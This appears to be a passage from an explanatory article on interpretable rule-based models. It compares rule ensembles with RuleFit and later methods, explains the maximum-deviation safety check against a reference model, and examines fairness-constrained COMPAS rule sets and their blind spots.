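|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules of any length, plus numerical features | 3.56 | 2.94 | 3.00 | 3.50 |
| RuleFit, plus numerical features | 3.59 | 5.34 | 3.50 | 4.88 |
| Support vector machines | 4.00 | – | 5.00 | – |
| Rules of any length | 4.19 | 3.19 | 4.88 | 3.75 |
| One-condition rules, plus numerical features | 4.75 | 2.56 | 5.00 | 1.94 |
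| RuleFit | 4.84 | 4.66 | 4.50 | 4.62 |
| Boosted trees | 5.31 | – | 3.38 | – |
| One-condition rules | 5.81 | 2.31 | 6.75 | 2.31 |

Most of the differences in predictive performance are not statistically significant. On both kinds of task, the top method significantly outperformed only one-condition rules without numerical features, and for classification only at the looser 10% level.

Its lead over RuleFit on the Brier score is half a place in the ranking on one data set. Even that lead is doubtful, because the published tables give RuleFit identical figures, including standard errors, for the Pima and Transfusion data. One of the two rows is probably a copying mistake. RuleFit also returned models with no rules on the liver-patient data. The researchers had to use a Python reimplementation because the original code was no longer supported, so the software may have caused some of RuleFit's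 failures.

The difference in size is much clearer. RuleFit's classifiers were three to four times as complex, a statistically significant difference. On the FICO credit data, the top method had a Brier score of 0.178 with a weighted count of 52, while RuleFit with numerical features scored 0.179 with a weighted count of 183. In regression, RuleFit's models were also larger on average, but the difference was not statistically significant.

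The new method did clearly worse on bike rentals, where its *R²* was 69%, compared with 83% for RuleFit and 84% for boosted trees. Wei and his coauthors suggest that refining the thresholds during the search could help with regression. But all the rule and tree methods in the comparison used the same thresholds, so the thresholds can't explain the gap. The limited search for rules is a more likely cause. In a preliminary test, exact pricing improved on the heuristic on some data. On tic-tac-toe, the ensemble was 98.0% accurate, while column generation had found a perfect rule set.

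Longer rules generally helped on large data sets and in regression, but on small data sets they sometimes fitted noise. They could also make models much more complex. On the musk data, which describe molecules, allowing longer rules raised accuracy from 96.8% to 98.4%, but in models tuned for the best Brier score, the weighted count rose from 263 to more than 1,200.

### Are large ensembles readable?

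Wei and colleagues argue that models with hundreds of weighted rules, which no one can take in at a glance, are rarely necessary. Predictions usually improve steeply over the first few rules and then level off, so a few tens of rules often come close to the best result. The researchers also suggest reading the rules with the largest weights first, and separating the one-condition rules, which can be plotted, from the longer ones.

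IBM's toolkit now does this automatically. It draws one plot per feature, ordered by how much each contributes to the additive part, and can list the longer rules separately. But the toolkit paper *One Explanation Does Not Fit All*, which Wei coauthored, says that reading a model with tens of rules may still take "a non-trivial investment of effort". *A Foundation Model for Zero-Shot Logical Rule Induction* (2026) raises a similar objection to RuleFit, that combining many weighted rules can make the whole less transparent even though each rule is readable alone.

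Overlap between rules is a large part of what makes an ensemble hard to interpret. One satisfied rule is enough to explain a "yes" from a rule set, but in an ensemble, several rules with small negative weights may offset one with a large positive weight, so reading only the largest weights can mislead.

The ensemble loses much more readability on some data sets than on others. On FICO, it was 73.9% accurate, about two points better than the rule set from column generation, but its weighted count of 56 is equivalent to 40 rules of two conditions each. On the Heart data, it was 84.6% accurate, compared with 78.9% for the rule set, and its weighted count was equivalent to only about four such rules.

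Kanamori (2023), in *Learning Locally Interpretable Rule Ensemble*, proposes counting only the rules that hold for a given case, since the others add nothing to its prediction. His method penalizes this number directly. In an example on the Adult data, the average person satisfied 1.1 of the model's rules and accuracy was 84.2%, compared with 3.8 rules and 83.0% for RuleFit. Having fewer rules to read helps a loan applicant who wants to know the reason for one decision, but an auditor checking the whole model still has to read every rule.

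### Later rule ensembles

Newer work has weakened both contrasts that Wei and his coauthors drew in 2019. In *Better Short than Greedy* (2021), Boley, Teshuva and colleagues kept boosting's approach of adding one rule at a time, but found the optimal rule at each step. Their search discards groups of candidates when a bound shows that they cannot contain the best rule. The resulting models consistently predicted better than those boosted with greedily built rules.

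Rules taken from trees can also produce better models than RuleFit does. Liu, Mazumder and Radchenko (2025), in *Extracting Interpretable Models from Tree Ensembles*, select and shorten the rules at the same time, whereas RuleFit has to keep each rule at its original length. On 25 regression data sets, with at most 25 rules, their method typically had a higher *R²* than RuleFit and three other pruning methods. In predicting how long patients would stay in intensive care, ten rules reached an *R²* of 0.31, compared with 0.32 for 1,000 boosted trees and 0.21 for a single tree. The ten rules are printed as a scorecard of days to add or subtract, which a doctor can total by hand. Their exact algorithm finds the best selection from the trees' rules, while column generation with exact pricing considers all possible rules. *SR4-Fit* (2026) also starts from rules taken from random forests.

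In *Interpretable Representation Learning for Additive Rule Ensembles*, Behzadimanesh, Le Bodic and colleagues (2025) let each condition compare a weighted sum of a few features with a threshold, which allows slanted boundaries. On a simplified version of the Banknote data, one rule with one such condition replaced two ordinary rules with four conditions in total. Their boosting method refits all the weights after each new rule and looks for the rule with the largest total error over the cases that rule covers. The 2019 pricing step uses the same quantity with a length penalty.

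On all ten data sets, this method needed the least complexity to match the average error of ordinary rule boosting, and on seven it cut complexity by more than half. On the red wine data, its complexity was 9, compared with 43 for ordinary rule boosting. The measure counts every feature in a weighted sum, so a condition that combines several features is not counted as if it used only one. However, the training sets had at most 500 cases, and the comparison did not include generalized linear rule models, so it does not show which of the two approaches gives shorter models.

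Behzadimanesh, Le Bodic and colleagues (2026) got more mixed results in a larger follow-up, *Sparse Oblique Rule Boosting for Simpler Additive Rule Ensembles*, which used 14 data sets and up to 3,000 training cases. Their method needed the least complexity to reduce prediction error by a quarter on seven data sets, and ordinary rule boosting needed the least on five. They acknowledge that a weighted sum is harder to work out mentally than a simple threshold, and that their complexity measure ignores this. But some combinations are familiar. In a model of diabetes risk, for example, their method can express body mass index, which doctors already use, as a single condition on weight and height. For less familiar combinations, they suggest restricting the weights to small whole numbers.

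## Why they favour readable models for high-stakes decisions

A wrong prediction about a loan, a diagnosis or a defendant can do serious harm. Lawless and colleagues argue that experts in these fields must be able to understand and criticize a model before relying on it. A loan officer can do this with the FICO rule set because its two rules are the whole model. If the model is a black box, whose workings users cannot follow, the officer can only criticize a post hoc explanation, which may be wrong about the case being decided.

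In *On the Safety of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Wei, Nair and colleagues (2022) argue that the main reason to use directly interpretable models is that an explanation of a black box can differ from the model itself. The explanation can match the model on nearly all cases but fail on an unusual one, making an applicant look harmless when the model's actual output is badly wrong.

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist who worked on Bayesian Rule Sets, goes further in her 2019 article *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions*, urging people to use interpretable models instead. Part of her case is the empirical claim, summarized in *Why are there many equally good models?* (2026), that a problem many different models solve about equally well often has a readable solution that performs as well as any black box. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), which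 Rudin co-wrote, describes a rough test for this, which is to train several very different kinds of model and see whether their accuracy is similar.

In Wei's experiments, how well readable models compared with less readable ones depended on the data set. On the FICO credit data, his models matched or came close to the accuracy of a random forest, but on bike rental data they were much less accurate than boosted trees. Predicting bike rentals is not a high-stakes task, but readable models may also be less accurate on medical data.

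### Post hoc methods in IBM's toolkit

Wei and his IBM colleagues were more permissive in *One Explanation Does Not Fit All*. Their toolkit, AI Explainability 360, offers Wei's two rule learners alongside methods that explain black-box models post hoc. To choose a method, users answer a short series of questions about whether they want to understand the data or the model, whether they want to explain one prediction (a *local* explanation) or the model's overall behaviour (a *global* one), and whether they can use a directly interpretable model or need to explain an existing one.

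The paper gives the example of a bank that wants to keep its complex approval process. A loan officer checking one approval can look at similar applicants the bank also approved. A rejected applicant can learn which changes to his profile might reverse the decision. An executive who wants to understand the model as a whole can use a *surrogate*, a simpler model that approximates the original.

The executive could train Wei's rule learner on the existing model's predictions. The resulting rule set would be as short and readable as any other, but the old model would still make the decisions, so the rules would be a post hoc explanation that may not match it. Rudin would advise the bank to replace the old model.

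### Measuring the largest disagreement

Wei and five co-authors set out in 2022 to turn the safety argument into something one can calculate. They compare the model under assessment, *f*, with a *reference model*, *f*₀, that people already trust. The *maximum deviation* is the largest difference between their outputs over a *certification set* of inputs:

$$\max_{x \in \mathcal{C}} \; D\big(f(x),\, f_0(x)\big).$$

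Here *C* is the certification set (not the complexity cap of the rule-set program) and *D* measures the difference between two outputs, such as predicted probabilities. The method uses scores or probabilities because yes-or-no outputs can only be the same or different.

Suppose two small decision trees estimate the probability that a borrower will repay. The new model *f* uses only income and gives 0.2 for low income and 0.9 for high. The reference model *f*₀ uses only debt and gives 0.1 for high debt and 0.8 for low. Each tree has two end points, or leaves, so there are four combinations to check.

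| Applicant | *f* | *f*₀ | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low income, high debt | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Low income, low debt | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| High income, high debt | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| High income, low debt | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 |

The maximum deviation is 0.8, for applicants with high incomes and high debts. The training data may contain very few such applicants, and then the disagreement would barely affect the result of an ordinary accuracy test. If the certification set excluded them, the maximum would fall to 0.6.

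The certification set should therefore contain every input the model could receive, however unlikely. Wei and colleagues give the example of a human body temperature of 27°C. The set can also go beyond the training data, for instance to women when a model was trained only on data from men. In their experiments, they drew a box around each case in the test data and gradually enlarged it until it covered all possible inputs. Simple shapes like these can include impossible combinations of features, which may make the maximum too high.

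A reference model might be an established formula such as a credit score, a readable model that experts have checked, or a system with a long record of use. For a medical device, it could be the version the US regulator has already approved. The paper warns that someone could pick a reference that hides a model's problems.

### Which models allow an exact answer

For two decision trees, the computer compares every pair of overlapping leaves, as in the table. A 20-leaf tree and an eight-leaf reference tree need at most 160 comparisons.

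Generalized additive models are also easy to check. Since each feature contributes separately to the sum, the computer can find each feature's highest and lowest contributions, then total the highs and the lows separately. With ten features that take ten values each, it checks 100 values instead of ten billion combinations. If the reference model is a tree, the computer repeats the calculation for each leaf.

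Tree ensembles, such as random forests, are harder because the computer has to pick one leaf from every tree so that all the chosen leaves overlap. Ten trees with eight leaves each give about a billion selections. Wei and colleagues search these systematically, tracking the largest deviation found so far and an upper limit on the maximum. Their experiments limited the search to two hours. If the search stops early, the true maximum lies between the two figures.

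Wei's rule ensembles belong with the tree ensembles once their rules have more than one condition. Suppose one rule adds 2 for "high income AND low debt" and another adds 1 for "high debt AND few accounts". The weights sum to 3, but no applicant can satisfy both rules, so the true maximum is 2. An ensemble of 40 rules, about the size of the one for the FICO data, has up to a trillion combinations of rules that hold and rules that fail. The paper classes generalized linear rule models as a special case of tree ensembles, which it describes as "not regarded as interpretable". The simpler variant with one condition per rule is additive and gives an exact answer.

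This means that readable models are not always easier to check than black boxes. A person can read each rule in an ensemble and still have no quick way to find the worst case. But a bound on the worst case can be enough. On the Adult data, the upper bound for a random forest was tight enough to show that the maximum deviation fell as the forest grew, perhaps because averaging over more trees smooths the predictions.

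The same framework gives a precise account of why post hoc explanations fall short. Let *g* be a readable surrogate for a black box *f*. If *D* behaves like an ordinary distance, then

$$\max D(f, f_0) \;\le\; \max D(f, g) + \max D(g, f_0).$$

If *g* is readable, the last term may be easy to compute. Suppose it is 0.1. We still know little about *f* unless we also know the largest gap between *f* and *g*. If that gap is 0.7, the black box could differ from the reference by as much as 0.8. Wei and colleagues knew of no post hoc method that guarantees a limit on the gap, and finding the gap may be as hard as the original problem. A surrogate's accuracy on average does not guarantee such a limit.

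### What the largest deviations revealed

In one case study, the reference was a decision tree for predicting income on the Adult data, and the new model was an additive model called an Explainable Boosting Machine. The models disagreed most about people with capital losses between $1,598 and $1,759. The additive model's curve for capital loss dipped oddly in that range, lowering the predicted chance of a high income. People who report such losses usually have high incomes, so the dip was probably an artifact. An expert could have spotted it in the plot, but calculating the largest disagreements located it directly.

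The second study used US mortgage applications from 2018. The reference tree gave a low chance of approval to applicants whose debt payments exceeded 52% of their income. The additive model gave some of them a much higher chance because they had requested a preapproval, which it weighted heavily. A lending expert might well prefer the tree's predictions for these applicants.

In the opposite direction, the tree gave a whole group of applicants the same 65% chance of approval, while the additive model gave much lower chances to those with low incomes, cheap properties and loans larger than the property's value. Here the additive model seems more sensible, and the tree used as the reference seems too crude. Wei and colleagues therefore warn that a large deviation is not necessarily a fault, and advise against choosing models simply by minimizing it. Experts can use the deviation to find cases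 to examine, but they still have to decide which model is right.

### Fairness constraints and the COMPAS rules

A model can cause harm without producing extreme outputs if its ordinary-looking mistakes fall mostly on one group of people. Lawless and colleagues added constraints against this to the integer program for rule sets.

With *P*₁ and *P*₂ as the positive cases in two groups, and *N*₁ and *N*₂ as the negative ones, the constraints are

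$$\left|\frac{1}{|P_1|}\sum_{i \in P_1}\xi_i - \frac{1}{|P_2|}\sum_{i \in P_2}\xi_i\right| \le \varepsilon_1, \qquad \left|\frac{1}{|N_1|}\sum_{i \in N_1}\sum_{k \in K_i} w_k - \frac{1}{|N_2|}\sum_{i \in N_2}\sum_{k \in K_i} w_k\right| \le \varepsilon_2 .$$

The first constraint limits the difference in *false negative rates*, the share of actual positives that the model misses. Used alone, it enforces *equality of opportunity*. Adding the second gives *equalized odds*, which also limits the difference in *false positive rates*, the share of actual negatives that the model wrongly flags. The second constraint is only approximate because, like Hamming loss, it counts a person twice if two rules wrongly cover them. In theory the true gap could be far larger than ε₂, but in the experiments it never exceeded the chosen limit on the training data.

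The program also needs a constraint that allows ξᵢ = 1 only when no chosen rule covers positive case i. The original program lets the solver set ξᵢ to 1, counting the case as an error, even when a rule covers it. This only adds to the loss, so it isn't a problem until fairness constraints are added. The solver could then appear to close a gap between groups by counting correctly classified cases in the better-treated group as errors.

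Lawless and colleagues tested the method on three data sets. On two, it was more accurate than the three competing methods at a given level of fairness. On the third, Adult, a form of logistic regression was more accurate without a fairness limit (85.2% against 82.5%), but the rule sets did better when the permitted gap was below 2.5 points.

One of the data sets concerns COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts have used to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The feature called Score Factor records whether COMPAS rated the person high-risk. Without fairness constraints, the method produced a rule set that predicts reoffending if any of these rules holds:

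- high COMPAS rating, AND the charge is not a misdemeanor; OR
- high COMPAS rating, AND not Black, AND the charge is a misdemeanor, AND under 45, AND male; OR
- high COMPAS rating, AND Black, AND at least 10 priors, AND under 45, AND male.

With equalized odds gaps limited to 5 points, it produced this one:

- high COMPAS rating, AND not Black, AND under 45; OR
- high COMPAS rating, AND Black, AND the charge is a misdemeanor, AND under 45, AND male.

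| Rule set | Accuracy | Gap in false negative rates | Gap in false positive rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 67.2% | 20 points | 22 points |
| Constrained | 65.1% | 1 point | 3.4 points |

By these figures, the constraint removed most of the disparity between Black and white defendants for about two points of accuracy. But the constrained set never predicts that a Black woman will reoffend, because its only rule for Black defendants requires them to be male, so it misses every Black woman who did. The constraint did not reveal this because it compared all Black defendants with all white ones, and Black women who reoffended make up only 3% of the data. The overall error rate for Black women did not reveal it either, because at 30% it was below average.

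The printed rules show this blind spot only in the set with the fairness constraint, although Lawless and colleagues write that both sets have it. The first rule of the unconstrained set does not mention race or gender, so it covers a Black woman with a high rating whose charge is not a misdemeanor. An earlier preprint, *Fair Decision Rules for Binary Classification* (2021), attributes the blind spot only to the constrained set. The proposed remedy is to apply the fairness constraint to four groups defined by race and gender together.

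Other oddities are just as easy to find. The constrained set flags a young Black man with a high COMPAS rating if his charge is a misdemeanor but not if it is more serious. It also explicitly applies different standards to Black and white defendants, which the law may forbid. The researchers kept race as a feature because using it, where the law allows, can make results fairer. In the mortgage study, Wei and colleagues removed all demographic features to reflect lending law. Every rule in both sets requires a high COMPAS rating, so these readable models only select among people COMPAS already rates high, and they don't explain how COMPAS produces its ratings.

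### Unstable rules and equally good alternatives

An expert who approves a rule set might reasonably ask why the method chose those rules. Lawless and colleagues acknowledge that a small change in the training data can lead to a very different rule set, and they show two that look different but perform almost identically. They write that making the training more robust is an open question. For a defendant near the decision boundary, the prediction may depend on which past cases were in the sample.

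Researchers call the collection of all nearly optimal models the *Rashomon set*, after a film whose characters give conflicting accounts of the same event. *Efficient Exploration of the Rashomon Set of Rule Set Models* (2024) defines it for rule sets as every selection of candidate rules whose objective value is below a chosen threshold. Equally accurate models are common in noisy tasks such as predicting reoffending, according to *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026). *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) adds that such models can disagree often about individuals.

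Rudin and her co-authors see an opportunity here, since people can choose from equally accurate models one that is also fair or easy to check. This answer is more satisfying for the model's designer than for a defendant who would have received a different prediction from another equally accurate model. Replacing the rules with a black box wouldn't help, because black boxes also have equally good alternatives, and their users are less likely to notice that these exist.

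Choosing a model well requires knowing the alternatives, which are hard to list. *When Interpretability Is Unequally Distributed* (2026) reports that methods for listing all good rule-based models tend to scale poorly as the number of candidate rules grows. *Falling Trees* (2026) reports that existing algorithms for listing such models do not consider predicted probabilities. MOSS, a method that Liu and Mazumder introduced in 2025, addresses the problem of choosing more directly. It treats stability as a goal alongside accuracy and brevity, and shows users the trade-offs among the three.

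### Are shorter rules easier to understand?

Wei and his co-authors limit a model's complexity, which is only a proxy for how well people understand it. They cite a 2016 user study to support choosing rule sets over decision lists, but that study is evidence about a model's format. It does not establish that a rule set with a complexity of 8 leads to better decisions than one with a complexity of 20.

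The constrained set of COMPAS rules is shorter than the unconstrained one, with two rules and eight conditions compared with three rules and 12 conditions. But a reader who considers each rule separately, without asking whom the rules leave out, could easily miss that together they exclude Black women.

Wei and colleagues note that researchers do not agree on how to measure interpretability. They instead ask how easily one can find a model's maximum deviation, meaning its worst disagreement with a trusted reference. This partly avoids the problem because that ease can be measured computationally, without assumptions about human readers. But people still have to interpret the disagreement, and user studies would be needed to test how well they do so.

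### Data without meaningful features

All of these methods assume a table with meaningful columns, such as age, debt or number of priors. A rule about the brightness of one pixel would be useless, even if it were short. Maximum deviation is similarly hard to apply to images, because most possible grids of pixels don't resemble anything, and a certification set that contained them all would be a poor guide to realistic inputs.

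Much of the data in credit and criminal justice comes in tables, so the restriction matters less there than in reading X-rays. For images, the IBM toolkit includes a method that tries to learn high-level features, which could in principle serve as conditions in rules, though the rules would be only as clear as those features. Wei and colleagues suggest that other interpretable models may be accurate enough for some text and image tasks, and that methods for verifying neural networks could eventually help to calculate maximum deviation. Those methods compare a network with a constant rather than with a second model, and researchers have mostly tested them on very small changes to an input, whereas the safety argument calls for a comprehensive check.
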